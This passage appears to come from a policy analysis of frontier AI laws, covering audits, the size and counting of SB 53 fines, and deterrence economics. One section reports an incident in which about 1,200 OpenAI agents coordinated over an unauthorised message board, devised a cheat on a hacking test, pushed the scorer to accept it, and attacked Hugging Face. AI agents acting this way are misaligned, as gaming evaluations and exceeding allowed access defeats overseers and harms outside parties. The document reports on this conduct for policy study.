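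The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The clause does not expressly mention staff interviews or model tests. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and restricting copying and note-taking.

The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to ensure compliance. To help readers judge the audit itself, the report must disclose the methods used, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

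Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact the report on the same grounds as its other published documents, and the auditor has no stated right to object. State officials have no guaranteed right to the full report. The legislature evidently expected them to obtain some unredacted reports, however, because it exempted any they hold from the state's public records law.

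A developer that fails to have the audit done can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. If it hired an auditor but withheld the necessary records, the state could argue that no audit "as required" had taken place.

Failing the audit carries no penalty of its own. The Attorney General can sue over conduct the auditor found, such as a breach of the framework, but must prove the breach in court. The redacted report might supply only a lead, in which case the state would have to subpoena the evidence.

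### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose a framework states that before each release the developer will ask the model 20 multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, and will add safeguards if the model answers more than 15 correctly. One auditor could check whether the developer asked the questions, recorded the answers honestly and applied the threshold. Another could assess whether 20 multiple-choice questions can reveal a dangerous ability, since the developer might do everything it promised and still have a useless test.

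Illinois requires the first kind of audit. The auditor must consider whether the framework covers the ten topics in the Act, but a framework can cover a topic without handling it well. The auditor's recommendations also concern how the developer can better ensure compliance.

Financial auditors face less of this problem because an outside body writes the accounting standards that companies must follow, whereas AI developers write their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers therefore have another reason to keep their promises modest, since an audit against a vague framework is easier to pass. Customers and officials might then mistake a clean audit report for evidence that the model is safe.

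However, there is a good argument for auditing compliance first. Experts disagree about how much testing is enough and which capabilities should stop a release. If auditors judged adequacy now, a private firm's opinion could determine what a developer may do, and another firm might reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Legislators could take a smaller step and require auditors to list every commitment that is too vague to check, so that readers would know how much of the framework the audit covered.

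### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI allowed an outside inquiry in August 2026, although no frontier AI law required one. Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and agents, conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

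The reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They said they took no payment from the company, in a statement quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Greenblatt's own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents in separate test environments using a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked across the whole hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats.

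The reviewers published this evidence quickly, 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility and about a month before California's Attorney General served his subpoena. It was also valuable because they could study the agents' reasoning and messages, which outsiders could not have reconstructed from the damage at Hugging Face.

OpenAI consented on the condition that the inquiry cover only an 18-day window. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI itself defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. The reviewers also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards, so they could describe what the agents did but could not assess whether OpenAI should have prevented it, which is the main question in California's lawsuit.

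OpenAI could also redact the report. In the opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, the reviewers state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they point out. Such a statement is a useful protection because it gives readers an outsider's judgment of whether the material they cannot see matters.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing extremely restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested compulsory inquiries into incidents above a set severity.

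The criticism of the terms seems fair, though the alternative in August was probably no outside inquiry. The larger weakness is that a company can refuse the next inquiry. Even an unpaid reviewer also has a reason to be polite if they hope to be invited back. There is no sign that this affected the METR and Redwood findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI.

### Levels of assurance

An audit can mean six days with selected records or a year with full access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

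At AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company.

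An auditor working at AAL-4, the highest level, could rule out any material deception by the company. But neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so even a good audit today cannot rule out a determined fraud, such as a developer keeping a second set of test results.

The proposal covers more than the state laws do. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would compare a company's conduct with regulations and industry best practice as well as with its own policies. They would also examine models that a company uses only internally.

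Illinois requires only an annual review, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. They recommend occasional deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the rest. Illinois's audit reports must describe their methods, which will let experts estimate the level of assurance, but most readers would find a standard grade easier to understand.

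*Frontier AI Auditing* lists 48 authors, many of whom work for organisations that could sell or perform such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. They know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in the market growing. The paper proposes some restrictions on auditors, such as a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of public companies after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

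### The Gujarat experiments

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested changes to this system with the regulator's help. They published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the usual rules. For the other half, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives:

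1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that the plant could no longer choose.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, usually within a few weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing acceptable numbers.

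Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups at the same time reported more honestly for the plants under the new rules. This suggests that incentives caused the difference, since these auditors had the same skill and equipment in both groups.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement compared with how much plants typically differ from one another. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could close a plant for serious violations.

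The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. A state that copied only the random assignment, for example, might get a much weaker result.

In a later study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists tested whether more inspections by the regulator's own staff would improve compliance. They roughly doubled the inspection rate for half of a sample of 960 plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves, and the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators. Using a statistical model, the economists estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

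### Applying the results to AI developers

Illinois will have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat, because developers will choose and pay their auditors. The conflict may be even stronger in Illinois, since an AI auditor with three clients could lose a third of its income if one left, while a Gujarat auditor who lost a factory could look for another among hundreds. But every frontier AI audit will attract public attention, and an auditor that approved a developer shortly before a disaster might never work again. No evidence so far suggests that reviewers of AI companies falsify results as the Gujarat auditors did.

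Central payment would be the easiest part of the experiment to copy. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act. Legislators could add auditors' fees to that charge and have the state hire the auditors. Developers would bear the same cost but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

Random assignment would be less effective with few qualified auditors. If there were only three, a developer could stay on good terms with all of them. Some would also have to withdraw from particular audits because they had worked for the developer or a rival. Random assignment would still prevent a company from dropping auditors who criticise it, and the state could require auditors to rotate as well.

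An audit of an AI model is harder to repeat than a measurement of factory smoke, which engineers can check by putting a second probe in the same chimney. A second AI team would need the same version of the model, the same tools and the same test conditions, and even then the model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The team could rerun a test many times and compare the overall results, but a small difference would not prove that the first auditor had lied. It would be simpler to check whether the developer's logs record the tests that the auditor described.

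The inspection study applies less directly here, because a regulator with half a dozen developers can visit all of them instead of guessing which to inspect. It still has to decide which of many models, tests and promises to examine closely. Whistleblower tips and incident reports would help with that.

### Costs and gains

A serious audit could cost $3 million a year, enough for ten specialists at $300,000 each. That equals the maximum Illinois fine for skipping a second or later audit. It is 0.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and trivial for the largest developers. Smaller companies do not have to hire an auditor. The greater burden may be on the developer's own safety staff, who would have to spend time explaining their systems to auditors when they could be improving them.

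Developers have good reason to protect their secrets, because someone who stole an unreleased model's weights could use the model without its safeguards. A careless audit could therefore create the kind of danger it was meant to detect. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and with security firms that try to break into their systems. Auditors can remove much of the risk by working on the developer's premises. Banning them from taking notes goes too far, because without notes they may be unable to defend an unwelcome finding against the developer's lawyers.

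A shortage of qualified auditors may be the most difficult practical problem. People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them can usually earn more by building them. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, since a long waiting period would exclude many former employees of AI companies, who know best where to look for problems. The European Union's code of practice commits companies to use outside evaluators in many cases but excuses those that search and cannot find a qualified one. Illinois has no such exception, so its developers will have to find an auditor by 2028. Accounting and consulting firms may fill the gap before they have much expertise.

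That would encourage box-ticking, where the auditor confirms that documents exist and meetings took place without assessing whether the tests were any good. The required assessment of internal controls could easily become this. A state body that reviewed a sample of audits and barred poor auditors would help, but Illinois has not created one.

An audit could detect violations that other enforcement methods would probably miss. An auditor with access to test logs could discover that a developer had invented a test, left out a bad result or released a model after it crossed a danger threshold. Outsiders reading the published documents would see none of this, and an employee might be too afraid to report it. The prospect of an audit also gives developers a reason to keep good records, which would help the state in a later lawsuit.

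An annual audit would often come too late to stop a particular release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days, and an audit months later could only have explained what went wrong. But California alleges that OpenAI failed to run the continuous monitoring it promised. If so, and if the failure was long-standing, an audit the year before might have found it. The Attorney General could then have acted before the breach, provided the redacted report included the finding.

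## How large the fines are, and how violations are counted

If an auditor, employee or investigator shows that a developer broke its own safety rules, a court must decide how many times it did so, because SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million "per violation". Skipping a promised test could count as a single violation, or as one for every model, every misleading statement or every day the company left the problem uncorrected. The maximum total fine can differ several hundredfold depending on how the court counts.

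### What could count as one violation

SB 53 does not define "violation". Its penalty clause, in Public.Law's copy, uses the singular for each thing a developer can get wrong: a document, a statement, an incident and its own framework. Courts could interpret that wording in several ways.

- A document is the easiest unit to count. The Act requires a framework, a report on each new model and, on the default schedule, a summary of internal risk assessments every three months. A developer that released five models and filed nothing all year could be missing ten documents, for a maximum of $10 million.
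- A model is a natural unit for the reports, since each new model needs its own. It is less obvious for the framework, which covers all of a developer's models. If a company skips a promised test on three models, a court could find one failure to comply with the framework or three.
- A false statement may appear in a report, a blog post and an interview. The Attorney General would count three statements, and the company's lawyers would call them one claim, repeated.
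- A broken commitment raises a similar dispute. The Act punishes a failure to comply with the framework, which a developer could read as one violation however many of its promises it broke.
- A day is the hardest unit to defend, because SB 53 has no daily penalty. New York's legislators wrote one for missing disclosure statements, at $1,000 a day, so a court could infer that a legislature that wants a daily count will ask for it.

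"Per violation" fairly clearly allows several penalties in one lawsuit, and the clause does not cap their total. California's legislators had included such a cap in the vetoed SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which would have limited penalties for auditors and operators of computing clusters to $10 million for related violations. SB 53 also lists its punishable acts separately, so a developer that skipped a test and then lied about it has probably committed at least two violations.

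### The maximum for one release

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model before release and that staff will monitor the model continuously. It then releases a model with neither the outside test nor the monitoring. In its transparency report, it falsely states that the outside test took place and leaves out the required summary of risk assessments. It repeats the false claim in a blog post and an interview. The Attorney General learns all of this 100 days after the release.

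A court could count the violations in at least four ways:

1. It could treat the whole release as one violation. The maximum is $1 million.
2. It could count one violation for each kind of punishable act, which here means a defective document, false statements and a breach of the framework. The maximum is $3 million.
3. It could count one defective document, three false statements and two broken commitments. That makes six violations and a maximum of $6 million.
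4. It could count the defective document and the two broken commitments again for each of the 100 days, and add the three statements. That makes 303 violations and a maximum of $303 million.

The third count seems closest to the wording of the Act, although a cautious judge might prefer the second. The fourth would require a judge to count violations by the day, a unit the legislature left out. The maximum fine for a developer that behaved this badly is therefore probably in the single-digit millions, but this will remain uncertain until a court rules.

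In New York and Illinois, it is also unclear which violations count as "subsequent." New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text that amended the RAISE Act, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one, and Illinois uses the same amounts. The maximum for the six violations in this example is $16 million if the last five all count as subsequent, but $6 million if the term covers only violations after an earlier judgment.

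### How severity limits the amount

The number of violations determines only the maximum total fine. Under SB 53, the penalty for each violation must depend on its severity, and there is no minimum. A judge who accepted all 303 violations but considered each one minor could award $10,000 apiece, or about $3 million. That is less than the $4 million another judge could award for just four violations that she considered grave.

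SB 53 ties the size of a fine to the severity of the violation but does not explain what makes a violation severe. Under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), by contrast, a judge setting a penalty can consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, as well as the defendant's assets and net worth. Because SB 53 refers to the severity of the violation, a developer could argue that its wealth is irrelevant. If courts agreed, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe no more for a given violation than one that had barely crossed the $500 million threshold.

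An abandoned draft offers some guidance. In July 2025, according to Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, the bill's author agreed to grade penalties by whether the developer knew of the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe:

- up to $10,000 if neither was true, with 30 days to correct a first violation and pay nothing;
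- up to $100,000 if one was true;
- up to $1 million if both were true, and up to $10 million for each later violation of that kind.

The legislature replaced these grades with the single word "severity". A judge could still reasonably ask the same two questions but would not be bound by the old amounts.

### Counting leaflets in the Johnson & Johnson case

California's courts have more experience counting violations under the UCL, which does not define what counts as one violation either. The best-known recent case involves pelvic mesh, a surgical implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon. The state proved that Ethicon's instructions and marketing misstated or left out serious risks, including chronic pain.

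In California's case against J&J, the trial court found 153,351 violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and 121,844 of its False Advertising Law. It imposed a civil penalty of $1,250 for each violation, half the $2,500 maximum, for a total of nearly $344 million (Tushnet 2022, *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal*).

The total was large because the judge counted every deceptive instruction leaflet and every marketing communication as a separate violation, reasoning that Ethicon had designed each one to help sell the product. Ethicon wanted the court to count days instead. Ten years of daily violations at the full $2,500 each would have come to about $9 million under each statute.

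The appeals court accepted the judge's method but removed $42 million in penalties for sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the representatives had said. The court rejected the argument that the remaining $302 million was excessive, noting that it was less than 1% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth, according to the Indian news outlet Udayavani. The penalty became final when the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

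California's courts do not accept every large count of violations. In a 1979 case about misleading newspaper advertisements, the state wanted to count each copy of the newspaper as a violation. An appeals court calculated that this method could produce a penalty of more than $2.5 billion from a single newspaper's circulation, and held that such a penalty would violate due process. It preferred to count at least one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. Later courts have counted every letter in a targeted mailing, and have estimated audiences from a percentage of television ratings.

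These cases matter for California's UCL claim against OpenAI. Xinhua's summary of the complaint mentions more than 80 incidents of lost control. Counting 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants would produce a maximum penalty of only $400,000. If the state proved that 100,000 people had read misleading safety assurances from OpenAI and then bought subscriptions, counting those people the same way would raise the maximum to $500 million. A company can therefore face much larger total penalties under a statute with a small penalty per violation than under SB 53, if the state can prove enough violations.

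A court would probably not count violations the same way under SB 53. If each reader counted as a violation, at up to $1 million each, one false blog post with 100,000 readers could bring a fine of $100 billion, an extreme version of the due process problem from 1979. The Act also punishes a developer that "makes a statement", and a company that publishes one post has made that statement once, however many people read it.

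### Counting cars in the Volkswagen case

Legislators can avoid much of this argument by specifying what counts as one violation, as the US Clean Air Act does for cars. A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a type of car, and the agency relies heavily on the manufacturer's own emissions tests. Volkswagen obtained certificates for diesel cars containing software that detected a laboratory test and reduced pollution only during it.

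Under the Clean Air Act, each sale of a car without a valid certificate is a separate offence. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, and the maximum penalty for most of the period was $37,500 per car, so in theory it faced penalties of up to about $22 billion. In January 2017 it agreed to a civil penalty of $1.45 billion, or roughly $2,500 per car. It also paid a criminal fine and spent much more on buying back cars and repairing the environmental damage.

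If the statute had counted false applications instead of cars, even 100 of them at $37,500 each would have produced a maximum of $3.75 million, less than Volkswagen might earn from selling a few hundred cars. Counting cars made the maximum grow with both the pollution and the company's sales.

SB 53 is closer to the version that counts applications. A developer that makes one false claim about a model faces the same maximum whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. AI has no exact equivalent of a car, because one copy of a model can serve many customers, but legislators could choose another unit that reflects a model's reach. For example, they could count each day a developer offers a model without the tests it promised in its framework. In the invented release, counting days would alone make the maximum $100 million. It would also give the developer a reason to withdraw the model,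 or run the missing test, as soon as it discovered the problem.

The Clean Air Act's penalty also rises with inflation. Congress set it at $25,000 per car, and adjustments had raised it to $37,500 by the time of the Volkswagen case. SB 53's penalty clause has no such adjustment, so its $1 million will lose value every year unless the legislature amends it.

### How the maximums fell

Under SB 1047, a developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. The calculation used average market prices for cloud computing, so a company with its own data centres could not have reduced the penalty by citing its lower costs. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, which put the maximum for a first violation above $10 million. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power,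 the maximum would have been $100 million.

These penalties were narrower than SB 53's because they would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a required document without endangering anyone would have owed no such penalty, although the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order it to comply.

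In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom still wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". A year later he signed SB 53, which sets a maximum fine of $1 million.

SB 53's maximum fine fell from $10 million in the July draft to $1 million in the final Act, but the $10 million maximum covered only repeated violations that were both knowing and dangerous. For less serious violations, the final Act is harsher on paper. A developer that knowingly published a false but harmless report would have owed at most $100,000 under the draft and can now owe up to $1 million. The final Act also dropped the draft's right to correct a first minor violation without paying.

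Legislators made the change in early September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025) lists it and a higher revenue threshold among amendments meant "to address opposition concerns". The committee called the result "much more lenient" than SB 1047. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says the bill was weakened because of lobbying by the technology industry.

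New York also lowered its maximum fines. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Those figures equal 10% and 30% of $100 million, the training cost at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply, though this may be a coincidence. After negotiations with Governor Hochul, the maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) mentions reports that Hochul had wanted a flat $1 million, so the higher figure for later violations looks like a compromise. The briefing describes fines "starting at" $1 million, but the statute sets the amounts as maximums.

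New York lowered its penalties mainly to be consistent with California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the reduction as part of a general move towards California's SB 53 that also gave both states the same definition of a large developer. Similar laws make compliance cheaper and weaken the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules. Consistency explains why the states should choose the same figure, but it does not show that $1 million is the right one. Illinois adopted New York's amounts in 2026.

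A better argument for lower penalties is that most violations are failures to publish, report or keep a promise, and most of them will injure nobody. A $30 million penalty for an incomplete document could seem disproportionate, and would encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks. The opposing argument is that the maximum is only for the worst cases. A judge who must consider severity can already impose a small penalty for an incomplete document, but cannot impose more than $1 million for a deliberate lie about whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. A low maximum is therefore a poor way to protect developers from harsh penalties for minor mistakes.

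### Fixed maximums and fines that grow with the company

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion. In California, it would take 1,500 violations, each fined at the maximum of $1 million, to reach the same sum.

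| Law | Maximum | What the maximum applies to |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% | Each violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, and $10 million for repeated violations of the worst kind | Each violation, graded by knowledge and danger |
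| SB 53, as enacted | $1 million | Each violation |
| RAISE Act (New York), as passed in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | Each violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | Each violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million, then $3 million | Each violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The fine as a whole |
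| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Each of three listed failures |

Counting violations also matters less under the European approach. The Commission sets a fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, up to the maximum, rather than multiplying a fixed amount by the number of violations. It must take account of any commitments the company made under the code of practice, and it can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

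Turnover is an imperfect measure of an AI developer's size. Most of Google's revenue comes from advertising, so a percentage of its turnover could produce a very large fine for a mistake in a small part of the business. A young developer may have modest revenue even though investors value it at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the same percentage would produce a much smaller fine. The €15 million alternative keeps the maximum from being trivial for such a company, but does not make it large.

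SB 1047 would have solved part of this problem by tying fines to the computing cost of the particular model, whatever else the company sold. But the developer holds the records of how much computing power it used, and could dispute the state's estimate. The price of computing also tends to fall, so a later model with the same dangerous abilities might carry a smaller penalty.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets a low maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000. Companies can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, failing to appoint a local representative when required, or disobeying a government order. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. A company that neglects the Act's safety duties for the largest models can be fined only if it then disobeys a ministry order to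 stop or correct the violation. The order is likely to matter more to a large developer than the fine, and SB 53 gives California's officials no equivalent power.

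## Whether fines of this size deter

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, about every eight minutes. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Investors in Anthropic's November share offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, while OpenAI had lowered its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion.

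Although the fine is small next to these figures, whether it deters an AI developer depends on how much the developer gains from a particular violation and how likely it is to be fined, rather than on the company's value. A billionaire who can park legally for $5 has no financial reason to risk a $100 ticket if wardens catch more than one illegal parker in twenty, even though the ticket is a tiny share of his wealth.

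### The deterrence model

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which first appeared in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person offends if they expect to gain more that way than by using their time and money differently. For a firm that weighs only money, the choice depends on three quantities:

- G, the gain from the violation, including any costs the firm avoids;
- p, the probability of punishment;
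- F, the penalty.

A firm complies when G, its gain from a violation, is less than the expected penalty pF, where F is the fine and p is the probability that a violation leads to the firm paying it. If an attorney general learns of half of all violations, sues over half of those and wins 80% of the suits, p is 0.2.

To deter a violation, the fine F must exceed the gain G divided by p, the chance of punishment, so the fine has to rise as that chance falls. If a firm is certain to be fined, a fine slightly larger than its gain is enough. If it is fined for only one violation in ten, that fine has to exceed the gains from all ten, because the firm keeps what it gained from the other nine.

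Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, explain why a government might prefer a larger fine to a higher chance of punishment. Raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, while catching more violators requires more investigators. But they also cite research suggesting that the chance of punishment can fall as fines rise, because juries hesitate to impose very harsh penalties and offenders work harder to avoid detection.

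Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of punishment than to its severity. ARI expects that without mandatory outside verification, California will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases, which would make punishment for ordinary violations very unlikely. If the view Becker reports is correct, larger fines would not fully solve that problem.

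### Two illustrations

The figures in both illustrations are invented, and both assume that a court imposes the maximum fine.

In Illustration 1, a developer doesn't publish the required report on a new model, which saves it perhaps $200,000 in staff time and legal review. A $1 million fine deters the developer if p, the probability of being fined, is above 0.2. Anyone can see that a report is missing, so p may well be higher. For simple publication duties, $1 million could therefore be enough to deter even a company worth $1 trillion.

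In Illustration 2, a developer skips a promised two-week safety test and releases a product early. The product earns $5 billion a year, so two weeks of revenue is $5 billion × 14/365, or about $192 million. If p is 0.2, the penalty must reach about $959 million to deter the company, which is about 959 maximum fines. A court would probably find only a handful of violations in one release.

| Probability of punishment | Fine needed to deter the missing document | Fine needed to deter the early release |
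|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | $200,000 | $192 million |
| 0.5 | $400,000 | $384 million |
| 0.2 | $1 million | $959 million |
| 0.05 | $4 million | $3.8 billion |

The $192 million is revenue, so it overstates the gain if the product is expensive to run. With a profit margin of 50%, the gain is $96 million. The company might also sell no more in total and receive the same money two weeks sooner. It would then gain only two weeks' interest on a year's revenue, about $19 million at 10% a year. At p = 0.2, the fine would still have to reach $96 million to offset that gain.

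The gain could also be larger than two weeks' revenue, because a company that launches before a rival may keep the customers it wins. Nolan reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that drew a complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, was part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this. Nolan put the possible fines in the millions of dollars, and a delay of a few days could easily cost more when companies are competing for coding customers.

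These calculations cover only money. Many managers obey the law because it is the law, and some developers would run the test anyway because they fear what an untested model might do. The fine matters most when a company is tempted to skip the test, for example because a competitor is about to launch.

### Penalties based on gain or harm

A legislature that wanted to set the fine, F, properly could start from what the violator gained, to make the violation unprofitable. It could instead start from the harm to others, so that the firm pays for the damage and goes ahead only if its gain is larger.

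In Polinsky and Shavell's theory, the best fine is the harm divided by p, the probability that the violator is fined. Where the harm is uncertain, they use its expected value. Suppose skipping a test raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is $10 million, so at p = 0.2 the fine should be $50 million. A developer that gains $192 million by skipping the test would skip it and risk the fine. If skipping the test instead raises the chance of disaster by 1 in 20, the expected harm is $500 million and the fine should be $2.5 billion, which would deter the developer.

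The first result is acceptable only if the company's gain is also a gain to society, but much of the profit from an early release may come at the expense of a rival that ran its tests. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster precisely enough to tell whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20. For the largest disasters, no company could pay the correct fine.

Penalties based on the offender's gain avoid the need to put a dollar value on a catastrophe, but they can fail to deter if a court underestimates the gain even slightly. Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993) gives the example of someone who gains $1,000 from a harmful act. If a court estimates the gain at $950, the offender keeps $50 and has a reason to act, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000.

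They also calculated the effect for a million imaginary people whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. When a court's estimates could be wrong by up to $1, gain-based penalties reduced the total benefit to society by 32% compared with error-free estimates, while harm-based penalties reduced it by less than 1%. Small errors matter so much for gain-based penalties because a penalty equal to the gain only just cancels it, so if the court underestimates the gain even slightly, the person still profits from the harmful act.

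One remedy is to set the fine at the violator's gain plus a further penalty. Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency calculates fines from the plant's economic benefit and the gravity of the violation, then adjusts for matters such as the plant's record (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2019, *Escalation of Scrutiny*). SB 53 refers only to severity. Even if a court calculated a gain of $192 million, it could impose no more than $1 million for the violation.

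### Fines based on turnover

Basing a fine on a percentage of turnover is a rough substitute for measuring the gain, because it assumes that larger companies usually have more to gain. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion (about OpenAI's annualised figure at the end of November, according to EconoTimes), the EU's 3% maximum is $1.5 billion. If the probability of being fined, p, is 20%, the expected penalty is $300 million, which exceeds the $192 million gain from the early release. The maximum fine would deter the company as long as p was above about 13%.

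This works less well for a company that grows quickly, because the EU bases the maximum on turnover in the previous financial year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion. The maximum fine in 2026 would therefore be about $138 million, less than Anthropic earned in a single day during the third quarter.

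The maximum fine lags behind Anthropic's growth but will soon rise. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Including the third quarter, it earned $33.3 billion in nine months, so the maximum for a fine imposed in 2027 will be over $1 billion. Legislators could avoid the lag by basing the maximum on the most recent four quarters.

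### When a scandal costs more than the fine

A company may also lose money because customers and investors stop trusting it. If that loss is large, F is much bigger than the sum a court orders, and a small fine may be enough to deter it.

The best evidence that reputation can matter more than fines comes from accounting fraud. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 firms that US federal authorities pursued for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, but the firms lost 38% of their market value on average when news of the misconduct came out.

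Karpoff and colleagues estimated that about 25% of that fall only corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated, and that another 9% reflected expected legal penalties. They attributed the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning lower future sales and worse terms from lenders and suppliers. By this measure, reputational losses were more than 7.5 times as large as all legal penalties.

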